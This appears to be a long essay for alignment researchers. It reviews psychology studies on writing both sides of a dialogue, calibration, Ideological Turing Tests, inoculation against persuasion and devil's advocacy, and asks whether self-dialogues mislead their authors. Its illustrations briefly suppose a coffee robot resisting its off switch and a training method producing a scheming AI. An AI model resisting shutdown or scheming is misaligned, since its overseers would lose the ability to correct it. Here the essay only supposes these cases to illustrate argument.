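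The viewers were also more like readers of a published dialogue than writers of one. If the result holds up, an expository dialogue could broaden its readers' thinking even when its author learned nothing from writing it.

One of the groups without a video first answered a series of questions about how far their view went, such as whether the parents, grandparents, or aunts and uncles should be allowed to stay. Only 4% of this group then discussed both options, compared with 25% of the people who first explained their view. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that questioning people about their own position tends to simplify their thinking. The result is tentative because each group had only about 30 people, but it suggests that a theorist who only elaborates a favorite view may not become more critical of it.

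Other researchers have used solo dialogues to measure skill, not to improve it. In *Constructed dialogs reveal skill development in argumentive writing*, 54 Chinese pupils aged 11 and 12 wrote dialogues alone after a four-month course of arguing with classmates, and did better than untrained pupils of the same age. Boyd (2018), in *The Effects of Collaboration on Student Writing Development*, compared an American class whose pupils wrote essays jointly with a classmate who disagreed with them and a class whose pupils always wrote alone. When the first class later wrote alone, they anticipated the other side's arguments better than the second. Both studies suggest that practice against real opponents makes pupils better at imagining a critic, but neither tests whether imagining a critic improves any other skill.

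### Reasons against one's own answer

Part of writing a dialogue is thinking of reasons why a favored answer might be wrong. Psychologists have studied this on its own, sometimes with questions that have known answers. Unlike the mayoral election, these questions let them measure accuracy and calibration. People are well calibrated if they are right about as often as they expect to be.

Suppose someone answers ten questions, is 90% sure of each answer and gets seven right. They are overconfident by 20 percentage points. If they write down some objections and become 75% sure of the same answers, their calibration improves, because they are now overconfident by only 5 points, but their accuracy is still 70%.

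Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard the rest. In their first experiment, people saw questions with two possible answers and listed reasons for and against each before choosing. Their confidence then matched their accuracy better than it did without the lists. In a second experiment, people chose first and then wrote a reason supporting the choice, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing reasons against the choice improved calibration, presumably because people had already thought of supporting reasons unprompted. If the same is true of dialogues, most of the benefit comes from writing the critic's lines, and theorists who give the best speeches to the character who agrees with them will gain little from the exercise.

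Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, studied people who did have a stake. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students given no further instructions rated the research that agreed with them more highly, and after reading both studies the two sides disagreed even more. Asking a second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no real difference. A third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and their bias largely disappeared.

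Of the last two instructions, the one that failed looks a lot like Woods's advice in *Steelman solitaire* to do one's best for each side. The builder/breaker rules are closer to the one that worked, because they specify what the writer should look for. A theorist could also use the students' question directly. For example, someone who dismisses a reassuring result from an honesty test because a model could easily fool the test can ask whether they would have raised that problem if the model had failed.

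The students in the third group became more even-handed about evidence, but the researchers had no correct answer about the death penalty to score them against.

### Two guesses from one person

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) used questions with correct answers. Participants estimated the dates of historical events, then assumed their first estimates were wrong, thought about why they might be, and used those reasons to make second estimates. Herzog and Hertwig averaged each pair of estimates, a method they called "dialectical bootstrapping". The averages were more accurate than the first estimates, and the improvement was larger than for people who simply guessed twice. Averaging with another person's estimate improved accuracy even more.

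Averaging two guesses can help even when the second is worse than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1850 and someone first guesses 1870, which is 20 years too late, then 1800, which is 50 years too early. The average is 1835, which is 15 years out. In general, the average is closer than the first guess if the second guess is off by less in the same direction, or by less than three times as much in the opposite direction. A second guess of 1880 would make the average worse than the first guess, because it is also too late, and by more.

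This is the clearest evidence that arguing with oneself can bring someone closer to the truth, but it comes from a task where the answer is a number and the errors in two guesses can cancel out. Chuck and Doug's disagreement over the mayor has no midpoint, and neither do most disputes about how a future AI system would behave.

### From undergraduates to alignment theorists

Nobody has run a trial like these on experts working on an unsolved problem, so we can only guess whether the gains would carry over to alignment. Some probably would more than others.

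The gain in breadth probably carries over in part to theorists. The undergraduates had plenty of room to improve, since 21 of the 30 essays contained no integrative comparison. A theorist who has worked on a question for years will already know the main objections and have less to gain. But Byrnes found the contradiction between two of his beliefs by making something very like an integrative comparison, and experts have more beliefs that could conflict.

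Breadth can also make people overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp had people answer questions about a case study as they read it in four parts. They grew more confident with each part but not significantly more accurate, and by the end over 90% of them were overconfident. The same could happen to a theorist who has filled ten pages with objections and replies, and who also has more material than before. In some experiments, people became surer of a view after arguing against the opposing case.

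The calibration result is harder to apply to alignment theory. In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, one of the two answers offered was correct, so a reason against the wrong answer favored the right one. In an open problem, the right answer may not be among those the theorist is considering. People who answer such quizzes also tend to be overconfident, so anything that lowers their confidence is likely to improve their calibration. Alignment theorists may be overconfident too, but nobody can score their answers to open questions. If a theorist goes from 90% to 75% sure that some training method would produce a scheming AI, we can't yet tell whether that is an improvement.

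Theorists should gain accuracy mainly in their numerical forecasts. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 could assume that this date is wrong, work out why, make a second estimate of 2034, and average the two to get 2042. Averaging helps more when the errors in the two estimates are less correlated. If each error has a standard deviation of *σ* and their correlation is *r*, the variance of the average's error is *σ*²(1 + *r*)/2. That is half the variance for a single estimate if the errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but 90% of it if *r* = 0.8, which is plausible for two estimates by one person.

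The formula also leaves out any error that affects both estimates equally. If the theorist overestimates by ten years how long it will take to build the necessary computers, and uses that figure in both estimates, the average will also be ten years too late. To remove that error, the imagined critic would have to question the figure.

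## How accurately can one person write the other side's case?

An imagined critic needs lines that the writer wouldn't think of unprompted in order to question an assumption that both characters share. David Hume had this problem in 1751 while drafting his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. The character Cleanthes argues that the order in nature is evidence of a designer, and the sceptic Philo attacks the argument. Hume sent a sample to his friend Gilbert Elliot, told him that Cleanthes was the hero, and asked for anything that would strengthen Cleanthes's side.

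Hume found Philo easier to write. He told Elliot that any leaning he had toward Philo's side had "crept in upon me against my will." He suggested that the best way to compose a dialogue would be for two people who disagree to write one part each and reply to each other, which would avoid the common error of "putting nothing but nonsense into the mouth of the adversary." If he had lived near Elliot, he said, he would have written Philo and left Cleanthes to his friend.

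Hume could even identify what Cleanthes's argument was missing. Cleanthes relies partly on how naturally people see design in the world, but people also see figures in the clouds and faces in the moon. Hume wanted Elliot to help him prove that the first tendency is more trustworthy than the second. Yudkowsky was in much the same position when he left a note where OpenPhil's answer should have been. Hume did write to someone who might have an answer, but Elliot seems to have given him little help.

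### The opponent's argument or the best one

Hume wanted Cleanthes to argue as a real believer would and to have the best argument available. These aims can conflict, and writers on LessWrong have disagreed about which matters more.

Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that people who disagree should usually try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test (ITT). What someone believes is a question of fact, and a person who improves the belief before describing it gets the fact wrong. Bensinger cares whether people can describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not whether they can copy the opponent's jargon or manner. He considers steelmanning a niche skill, useful for brainstorming.

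He quotes Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, who agree about this if not about biological anchors. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views." Yudkowsky thinks a steelman usually turns out weaker than the argument it replaces. (Holding this view evidently doesn't guarantee success, since Karnofsky later had to correct the beliefs that Yudkowsky wrote for OpenPhil.)

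Yudkowsky also explains why the exact argument can matter even when both sides accept its conclusion. Suppose a critic thinks the coffee robot is harmless because its designers will correct it in time. The theorist finds this reason unconvincing and replaces it with one that seems better, which is that the robot is too weak to gain by resisting. Both agree that today's robot is harmless. But when the theorist argues that a stronger robot would be dangerous, the critic has no reason to agree, because the critic's confidence never depended on the robot being weak.

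Zack Davis, who wrote the Doomimir and Simplicia dialogues, takes the opposite view from Bensinger. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis (2024) points out that an ITT measures how well someone models another person's model of the world, whereas he usually wants to model the world itself. He couldn't pass an ITT for believers in extrasensory perception, which seems fine to him given his limited time. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass an ITT for his views before they speak, because some would then never tell him about his mistakes.

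Davis's best argument is about bad objections that are close to good ones. A theorist can refute the poor critic's point about the coffee robot's lack of feelings and learn nothing, but one who tries to repair the objection might ask what else could make the robot leave its off switch alone, and find the cost *c* of disabling it. Davis compares this to programming, where he often accepts a colleague's suggestion after changing it himself, and nobody feels misrepresented.

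Davis concedes that an ITT is a useful check that two people aren't talking past each other, and a crucial remedy for someone whose "improved" arguments are worse than the originals. A commenter on his post goes further and asks how anyone can steelman an idea without understanding it first. Understanding does seem to have to come first when the idea belongs to an unfamiliar school of thought. But the theorist with the coffee robot could find *c* without knowing what any particular critic believes, so passing an ITT isn't always necessary for finding a good objection.

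Davis's method is less useful to someone writing alone than it is to Davis. He repairs criticisms from people who know things he doesn't, but the author of a self-dialogue has to invent both the faulty criticism and the repair.

Another commenter under Davis's post suggests that steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people, which settles most of the dispute for dialogues. In a self-dialogue, the writer wants to know whether a position is true, so the critic should make the strongest argument the writer can find, even if nobody holds it. Once the writer publishes and claims to have answered the skeptics, that claim is about people, and it's false if they have other reasons. Byrnes could write his Optimist without passing anyone's ITT, but he had to know what Christiano meant before replying to his proposal.

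One character can both present real critics' arguments and improve on them if the writer marks which lines come from the critics and which are the writer's own. Bensinger similarly recommends that writers treat building a stronger argument and modelling the actual one as separate goals.

### A bet against Paul Krugman

The ITT began as a challenge between economists. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can simulate conservatives but conservatives can't simulate liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, replied in June 2011 that people could measure this. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes him as calling the ability to pass such a test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom."

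Noahpinion's *Against Ideological Turing Test* (2014) reproduces Caplan's procedure. He would join five randomly chosen liberals with social science PhDs in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, reposted on his own site, Bet On It, Caplan offers to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. A commenter on the original Econlib post (2011) predicted that Krugman wouldn't take part.

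The five real liberals give the votes a baseline. If 60 readers vote and none can tell the difference, about 10 will pick Caplan by chance. If 40 pick him, he has missed something that liberals recognize in each other. The hour of questions also makes the test hard to pass with memorized slogans, since a reader can ask for the reason behind an answer.

Few attempts since have been as careful. A libertarian who blogs at the same law site tried to simulate liberal arguments that month, and describes the reactions in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). More readers thought his simulation was inaccurate than accurate. He blamed this partly on readers already knowing he was a libertarian, which put them on their guard, and partly on using too little aggressive rhetoric. Under Bensinger's version of the test, the second reason shouldn't count, because it concerns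 how liberals talk rather than what they think.

Readers of an alignment dialogue usually know the writer's view too, so they may judge the critic's lines more harshly than judges who didn't know it. This is a reason to discount some of their complaints, but not those where a reader can name a specific belief the writer misrepresented.

The result also depends on whom the writer has to resemble. UnHerd notes that Caplan could easily have found plenty of people who don't understand their own side's arguments if he hadn't restricted the test to people with PhDs. Imitating an anonymous commenter is easier for an alignment theorist than imitating Karnofsky. Caplan also admitted that the test doesn't work well for highly idiosyncratic views. Alignment has many of those, and for some of them it would be hard to find five other people who agree.

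### Vegans, Leavers and vaccine refusers

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated every reason.

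The researchers judged each imitation by two standards, one absolute and one relative. It met the absolute standard if a real member of the imitated side rated it 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree"). It met the relative standard if it scored at least as high as that side's average rating of its own members' reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Writers | Writing as | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of real reasons | Passed absolute standard | Passed relative standard |
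|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

The imitations did worse than the real reasons in every row, but never by more than about three-quarters of a point. Hume's fear of putting nonsense into the adversary's mouth therefore looks exaggerated for arguments that everyone in Britain had heard for years.

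The vegans' score rises from 32% to 71% because non-vegans were lukewarm about all the reasons, including each other's. Their average rating of 4.49 rounds down to 4, so a vegan could pass the relative standard with a reason that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. Brand and colleagues say it is open to interpretation whether the overall pass rates are surprisingly high or low. Real members' reasons wouldn't always pass either, since many must fall below their own side's average.

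Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study of 1,648 people that reached a similarly encouraging conclusion about American party politics.

Alignment theorists should be cautious about applying this result to their own dialogues. Many of the British writers added sarcasm or insults to the other side's reasons, which the researchers removed before showing the reasons to raters. One person wrote that vaccine refusers are "idiots" who think they will become magnetic. The raters saw only the belief about becoming magnetic, reworded in the first person. Nobody edits a published dialogue in this way, and readers who meet a sneering version of their view may reject it even if they hold the underlying reason.

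The writers also only had to give separate reasons, while a critic in a dialogue has to keep answering the replies to an objection. Many people could have written the competent critic's opening question about the coffee robot, but the follow-up about correcting the machine in time took more knowledge of the position. Unlike a list of three reasons, Caplan's hour of questions would test for that knowledge.

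Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons an opponent might give rather than the best reasons, and the raters judged whether they agreed with each reason, not whether it was sound. So the experiment measures something close to what Bensinger wants but provides little evidence about Davis's standard. A bland reason that everyone on one side accepts will pass easily, but it may not weaken the other side's view.

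Vegans and non-vegans who more often read about veganism or discussed it with opponents were less likely to pass the absolute standard, and people who often discussed vaccines with opponents did slightly worse, if anything, than those who rarely did. The researchers, who had expected both habits to help, suggest that people may become more isolated from their opponents as they research a topic, or may report their own habits inaccurately. So ten years of arguing about alignment may not make a theorist good at writing the other side's case.

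People who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant or immoral, but the size of this difference varied a lot. Among people writing about veganism, 44% of those who failed the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents are immoral, compared with 70% of those who passed. Under the relative standard, the figures were 56% and 58%. The study doesn't show whether contempt makes people worse at imitating an opponent or knowing the opponent's reasons reduces contempt.

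### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

The British writers could draw on reasons they had heard from other people. Psychologists have also studied whether imagining oneself in another person's place helps in working out what that person thinks. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report 25 experiments on this in *Perspective mistaking*. They told some participants to adopt another person's perspective, then checked their judgments of what the person thought or felt. The tasks ranged from reading emotions in faces to predicting a spouse's preferences.

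Telling people to imagine the other person's perspective didn't reliably make them more accurate. In a final experiment, people made better predictions when they could talk to the other person beforehand, but not when they only imagined that person's perspective.

According to Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them*, perspective-taking makes people more likely to empathize and less likely to fall back on their own biases and on stereotypes. But someone who gives up a self-centered guess still needs a better one to replace it. Suppose a theorist who expects AGI in 2032 assumes that a certain skeptic expects it in 2040. The theorist then decides that this is too close to their own view and changes the guess to 2100. If the skeptic's real answer is 2050, the error has grown from 10 years to 50.

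Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that imagining the other side in a conflict can push the two sides further apart, and recommends asking and listening instead. For a theorist who has spent years in a public dispute about AI risk, writing the other side's case is probably closer to this than to guessing what a spouse would like.

However, reading someone's mood from a photograph is very different from writing out a published argument. Theorists can read what their critics have written, which is a slow way of asking them. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence against trying to imagine what Yann LeCun would say without consulting what he has written. A writer who starts from LeCun's five replies to Russell has new information to work with, but only until the dialogue reaches a question LeCun never discussed.

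*Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of this research, also concludes that getting people's views directly from them is the most widely effective method, and that people seem largely unable to tell whether the method they are using works. A writer's confidence in having represented an opponent accurately is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the writer would do better to make predictions and count how many come true.

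### Scoring a list of objections

A simple way to test how accurately a theorist can write the other side's case is to have them list the objections they expect before publishing, then compare the list with the objections readers raise. In an invented example, a theorist writes a dialogue about the coffee robot and lists 8 objections that readers might make to its main claim. Readers raise 10 distinct objections, 4 of which are on the list.

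*Precision* is the share of the predicted objections that readers raised, 4 ÷ 8 = 50%. *Recall* is the share of the readers' objections that the theorist predicted, 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. The theorist needs both figures because either is easy to inflate alone. A theorist who lists 40 objections and matches 8 of the 10 has 80% recall but only 20% precision, and probably hasn't thought hard about most of the 40. One who lists only the most obvious objection may get 100% precision and 10% recall.

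When readers see the dialogue matters more than how the score is calculated. If they see it before giving their objections, those who are satisfied by a reply won't raise that objection, and the theorist loses a match for having answered it well. Other readers may repeat objections they have just read. It is better to show readers only the claim and the argument for it, collect their objections, and then show them the dialogue.

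Someone other than the theorist should decide what counts as a match, preferably by asking whether two objections attack the same premise for the same reason. "Robots don't have feelings" and "pressing the button might cost the robot something" both suggest that the robot won't resist, but a writer who prepared for the first hasn't prepared for the second. When there are few objections, each decision can change the scores a lot. One more match would raise the precision in the example from 50% to 63% and the recall from 40% to 50%, so a writer should compare scores over several dialogues before drawing strong conclusions.

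Predicting an objection is only the first step. The theorist can go back to the readers who raised the four matched objections and ask each of them whether the critic in the dialogue states the objection fairly and whether the reply answers it. Continuing the invented example, suppose 12 readers raised them:

| Matched objection | Readers who raised it | Accept the wording | Accept the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
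| Designers will correct the robot in time | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Resisting is too risky for a weak robot | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A penalty could outweigh the gain from resisting | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody would give a robot only one goal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 4 |

Nine of the 12 readers recognize their objection, but only four think the theorist has answered it. The theorist can fairly claim to have covered the first objection, but not to have answered the people who hold it. In the last row, both readers reject the wording. Perhaps they meant that engineers no longer build systems by writing down a goal, while the critic in the dialogue says only that a robot with a single goal would be a silly product. The theorist should rewrite that line before defending the reply to it.

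Counting readers also changes the recall. If each of the six objections the theorist missed came from only one reader, then the theorist predicted the objections of 12 readers out of 18, or 67%, because the objections they missed were the unusual ones. The 67% figure is more relevant to whether the theorist has answered the critics, but an objection from one reader may matter as much as one from five in finding out whether the theorist's thesis is true.

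Low precision also matters less in a self-dialogue. Four of the theorist's eight objections had no match, but one of those might be the best of the eight, a steelman no reader had thought of. A theorist who dropped it to improve the score would be discarding what Davis recommends looking for.

The score leaves out objections that nobody raised, but a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch. In the example, the readers found 4 of the theorist's 8 objections, or half. If they also found half of all possible objections, then their 10 imply a total of 20. The theorist and the readers found 8 + 10 − 4 = 14 between them, which leaves about 6 that nobody raised.

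This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every objection was equally easy to find, but neither is likely. Some objections are obvious to everyone, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance, and the true total is probably above 20. But if some of the theorist's unmatched objections are worthless, the estimate is too high. The method also can't count objections that depend on ideas nobody in the field has had yet.

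The readers who comment may also be the wrong ones to judge by. People who think a post is hopeless often don't comment, and those who do can accept a bad reply or reject a good one. The score also gives every objection the same weight, so a writer who predicts nine objections out of ten has a recall of 90%, even if the one they missed refutes the claim.

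## Can answering a critic one wrote oneself create false confidence?

A theorist who has answered many self-written objections may find it harder to take a new one seriously when somebody else raises it. Psychologists have studied several ways arguing makes people more confident in a view or harder to talk out of it. None of the experiments described here tested alignment theorists or people who wrote both sides of a dialogue, so applying the results to imagined critics takes some guesswork.

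Extra confidence is sometimes justified, because a claim that has survived a serious attack deserves more trust than one nobody has attacked. How much more depends on how likely the attack was to expose the claim if it was false.

### What surviving an attack is worth

Suppose a theorist is 60% sure of a claim, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1, and then writes a dialogue in which the claim survives. By Bayes' rule, the theorist should multiply the odds by the chance that a true claim would survive the dialogue, and divide by the chance that a false one would. Here are three critics, with invented chances:

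| Critic | A true claim survives | A false claim survives | Justified confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to lose, because the author has chosen the winner | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Weak | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| Strong | 90% | 30% | 82% |

Surviving the strong critic justifies a large rise in confidence because that critic would have exposed a false claim 70% of the time. If the claim had failed, the theorist's confidence should have dropped to 18%. The theorist shouldn't become more confident after a dialogue that could never have made them less confident.

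In practice the theorist has to guess these percentages. Someone who mistakes a weak critic for a strong one ends up 82% confident when only 61% confidence is justified.

### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire compared people who have never heard one of their beliefs attacked to people raised in a germ-free environment, who look healthy but have no defenses. Refuting a weak attack should then work like a vaccine, which is why psychologists call the effect *inoculation*. McGuire needed beliefs that nearly everyone held and nobody questioned, so he used health advice such as brushing your teeth after every meal and having a chest X-ray every year.

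McGuire and Papageorgis tested the idea on students in 1961, and *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) reports the results. For some beliefs, students read a refutation of arguments against the belief. For others, they were given each argument in a single sentence and wrote the refutation themselves. For still others, they read or wrote arguments in favor of the belief. Two days later, they read a stronger attack and rated their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale. If they had read or written a refutation, the attack used the same arguments that the refutation had addressed.

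| Preparation | Average belief after the attack |
|---|---|
| Read a refutation | 11.51 without underlining the main points, 11.13 with |
| Wrote a refutation | 9.19 with an outline, 9.46 without |
| Read supporting arguments | 7.47 without underlining, 7.63 with |
| Wrote supporting arguments | 7.94 with an outline, 6.53 without |
| None | 6.64 |

Without any attack, the average was 12.62. The attack therefore lowered it by about 6 points among unprepared students, 3.3 among those who had written a refutation, and 1.3 among those who had read one.

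Someone who writes a dialogue also writes the refutation, and writing refutations protected the students less. But the students were bad at it. Foster (1968) notes in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* that about half of those who wrote without an outline produced one argument or none, and that those with an outline merely reworded it. A theorist would write much better refutations and might get more protection from them.

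In a later experiment that Vinson describes, writing also protected students better than reading did against new arguments, ones they hadn't refuted. McGuire's explanation was that people who have had to answer an objection without help want better material and go looking for it, while people who have read a good answer think the matter is settled.

In another experiment, students who had read a refutation a week earlier rated an attack as less credible than unprepared students did, even when the refutation had dealt with arguments that the attack didn't use.

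Students who spent the week reading up on the question may have had good reasons for resisting. Doubting an argument because someone has refuted a different one is harder to justify. The experimenters chose which arguments to refute, and in a dialogue the theorist chooses, so refuting the chosen objections gives little reason to doubt the others.

This spillover to new arguments doesn't always appear. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) ran the whole experiment in one two-hour session with 168 students. The attack reduced belief from 12.44 to 9.94 without preparation and to 9.96 when students had first read a refutation of other arguments, so the refutation gave almost no protection. McGuire suspected that the spillover takes time to develop. If so, a theorist would be harder to persuade when readers start commenting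 than just after finishing the dialogue.

Refuting the attack's own arguments did work within the session, and it worked about equally well whether the refutation came before the attack or, as in a dialogue, after it.

The students' confidence in their beliefs was a poor guide to how well they would resist arguments against those beliefs. Supporting arguments raised belief the most, to 13.48, but gave little protection. Refutations gave the best protection against the arguments they covered, though they did not raise belief at all. A theorist could therefore become harder to persuade without noticing.

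The treatment also worked whether or not a belief deserved protection. McGuire told the students afterwards that he had prepared the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. One of the beliefs was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, which doctors no longer recommend.

Alignment theorists rarely hold views that nobody questions, and McGuire expected different results for beliefs that people know to be controversial. By 1978 even toothbrushing was no longer beyond question, as Vinson's students gave it the top mark on only 20 of 80 scales. Pryor and Steinfatt, whose work Vinson extended, found that supporting arguments protected strongly held beliefs as well as refutations did. But Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, found an inoculating effect for a controversial belief when people had to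 defend it in a group. Defending a controversial belief is closer to a theorist's situation, though a group discussion involves other people.

### Surer after resisting

People can also become more certain of a view as soon as they resist an attack on it. Blankenship (2023) gives the example of someone who opposes fracking and comes across information in favor of it. If this person thinks of replies and still opposes fracking, they may hold their opinion more firmly than before.

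In several experiments that Tormala and Petty reported in 2002, people became more certain of their views after an attack only when they believed the attack was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. In later experiments, people who argued against a message became surer of their views only if the message came from an expert. This effect appeared mainly in people who thought hard about the message.

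Up to a point, Bayes' rule supports becoming more confident after surviving a strong attack than after surviving a weak one. But people respond to how strong they *believe* the attack was, and a writer who has worked hard on the critic has an obvious reason to believe that the critic was strong. Naming the critic after an expert could have a similar effect, because the name carries the expert's reputation even if the dialogue leaves out the expert's best arguments.

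Rucker and Petty (2004) studied people who tried and failed to find fault with a persuasive message. Such people can end up surer of its conclusion than if they hadn't tried to argue against it. A theorist who plays the breaker and runs out of counterexamples is in much the same position.

Whether that certainty is justified depends on how good the person searching is at finding errors. If a good mathematician spends a week looking for an error in a proof and finds none, the proof is probably sound, but the same search by someone who can't follow the notation is almost no evidence. In alignment theory, it isn't clear that anyone is yet good enough at finding errors for a failed search to be strong evidence.

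But some research finds that people who resist an attack sometimes become less certain, for instance if they notice that their replies were poor. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude mainly has on thought and behavior, so it doesn't always make the attitude stronger. Someone who finishes a dialogue certain only that they are torn might then be easier to persuade.

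In a thesis, Lindenberger tried to separate the effect of how much people think about a message from the effect of how much they believe they have thought about it. He found no clear evidence that either independently affects resistance, though he acknowledges that his manipulations of both may have been too weak. So it's uncertain whether merely feeling that they had thought hard about the critic's case would make a theorist more stubborn.

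### A critic who doesn't mean it

A *devil's advocate* argues against a position because the role requires it, not from conviction. From 1587, the Catholic Church used one to look for everything negative about candidates for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional office in 1983 and later invited the essayist Christopher Hitchens, a sincere critic, to argue against Mother Teresa.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks sincerity makes a large difference. She describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. The researchers had written all the messages each participant saw. Every participant favored compensation below $150,000, and two of the other three people seemed to agree.

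The remaining person either agreed too or argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth concludes that the latter group seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right.

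Perhaps the participants doubted that the advocate believed the arguments. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with a management problem. Groups discussed it for eight rounds with a dissenter who worked for the researchers and typed from a script. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate held the view she was arguing, some knew that she held the opposite view, and some didn't know what she believed. Afterwards everyone suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the participants who faced a sincere dissenter instead of a devil's advocate came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. Knowing that the devil's advocate believed her own arguments made no difference.

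Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone playing a part because nobody can persuade that person to change position. Someone writing a dialogue knows that the critic is playing a part. Byrnes half believed both of his characters, but if the result carries over to written dialogues, believing the critic's lines may not make up for the critic being a role.

This result may not carry over to a critic one wrote oneself. The participants were listening to another person, and some of the effect probably came from the discomfort of facing someone who really disagrees. Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, but they didn't measure whether people became too confident or reached the right answer.

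Participants may have been reasonable to take the sincere dissenter more seriously, even though the arguments were the same. A sincere dissenter is evidence that someone has considered the case and reached the opposite conclusion. An imagined critic provides no such evidence, so a writer has some excuse for being less impressed. But a devil's advocate who argues badly gives the writer no reason to become more attached to their first view.

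Role-play can still help. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic also proposes an alternative, in 25 groups given a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions. Both methods were role-play, so this doesn't contradict Nemeth, but it gives some support to the builder/breaker rule that the critic only has to attack the proposal, not offer a better one.

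### Debaters who didn't choose their side

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organizers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion. The researchers asked the debaters about relevant facts and how confident they were in their position, and paid them for accuracy so they had a reason to say what they really believed.

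Before the debate started, debaters' factual beliefs already leaned toward their assigned side, and they had become more confident in that side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it remained after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accuracy. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, also found that debaters' attitudes changed, as shown by what they were willing to donate to.

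This result is the hardest here to defend as a fair response to evidence, because a random draw is no evidence of whether a motion is right. The debaters may have found different facts while preparing, but they knew they had looked for facts on one side. They then spent an hour hearing the other side, which should have brought the two groups' views closer together.

The debaters argued for only one side. The simplest prediction for someone who argues for both in turn is that the effects cancel out. Suppose that arguing for a side multiplies a writer's odds on it by 1.5. A writer who starts 70% sure of a claim rises to 78% after writing the theorist's speeches and falls back to 70% after writing the critic's. If the writer puts less effort into the critic's speeches, so that they shift the odds by a factor of only 1.2, the writer ends up 74% sure without having learned anything.

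Foster's thesis offers a little evidence that writing the critic's lines can itself move the writer toward the critic's view. In a pilot study, psychology students had five minutes to write arguments against statements, most of which they agreed with. Some students' opinions moved toward what they had written, and more had moved a week later. Foster had no comparison group that wrote nothing, and students who started at "strongly agree" could move in only one direction, so part of the shift may be chance. But the result fits Koriat and colleagues' finding that writing reasons against one's own answer reduces overconfidence.

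The risk of false confidence may depend largely on whether the writer is trying to persuade anyone. In a laboratory experiment, people who learned that they could earn money by persuading others became more confident about their own performance on a test. Someone writing an expository dialogue has a similar goal from the start. Someone writing a self-dialogue doesn't have to choose a side until the end, so self-persuasion should be weaker, though a writer with a strong favorite may still behave like a debater.

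### When a dialogue is most likely to mislead

These findings and the arithmetic suggest four conditions under which a dialogue is most likely to leave its author too confident. The conditions are inferences, since nobody has tested them on theorists.

An author who knows in advance which side will win should gain no confidence from the result. But the author still spends hours trying to make one side convincing, which seems to be what raised the debaters' confidence. The students in whom Zavala and Kuhn found benefits had no preferred side.

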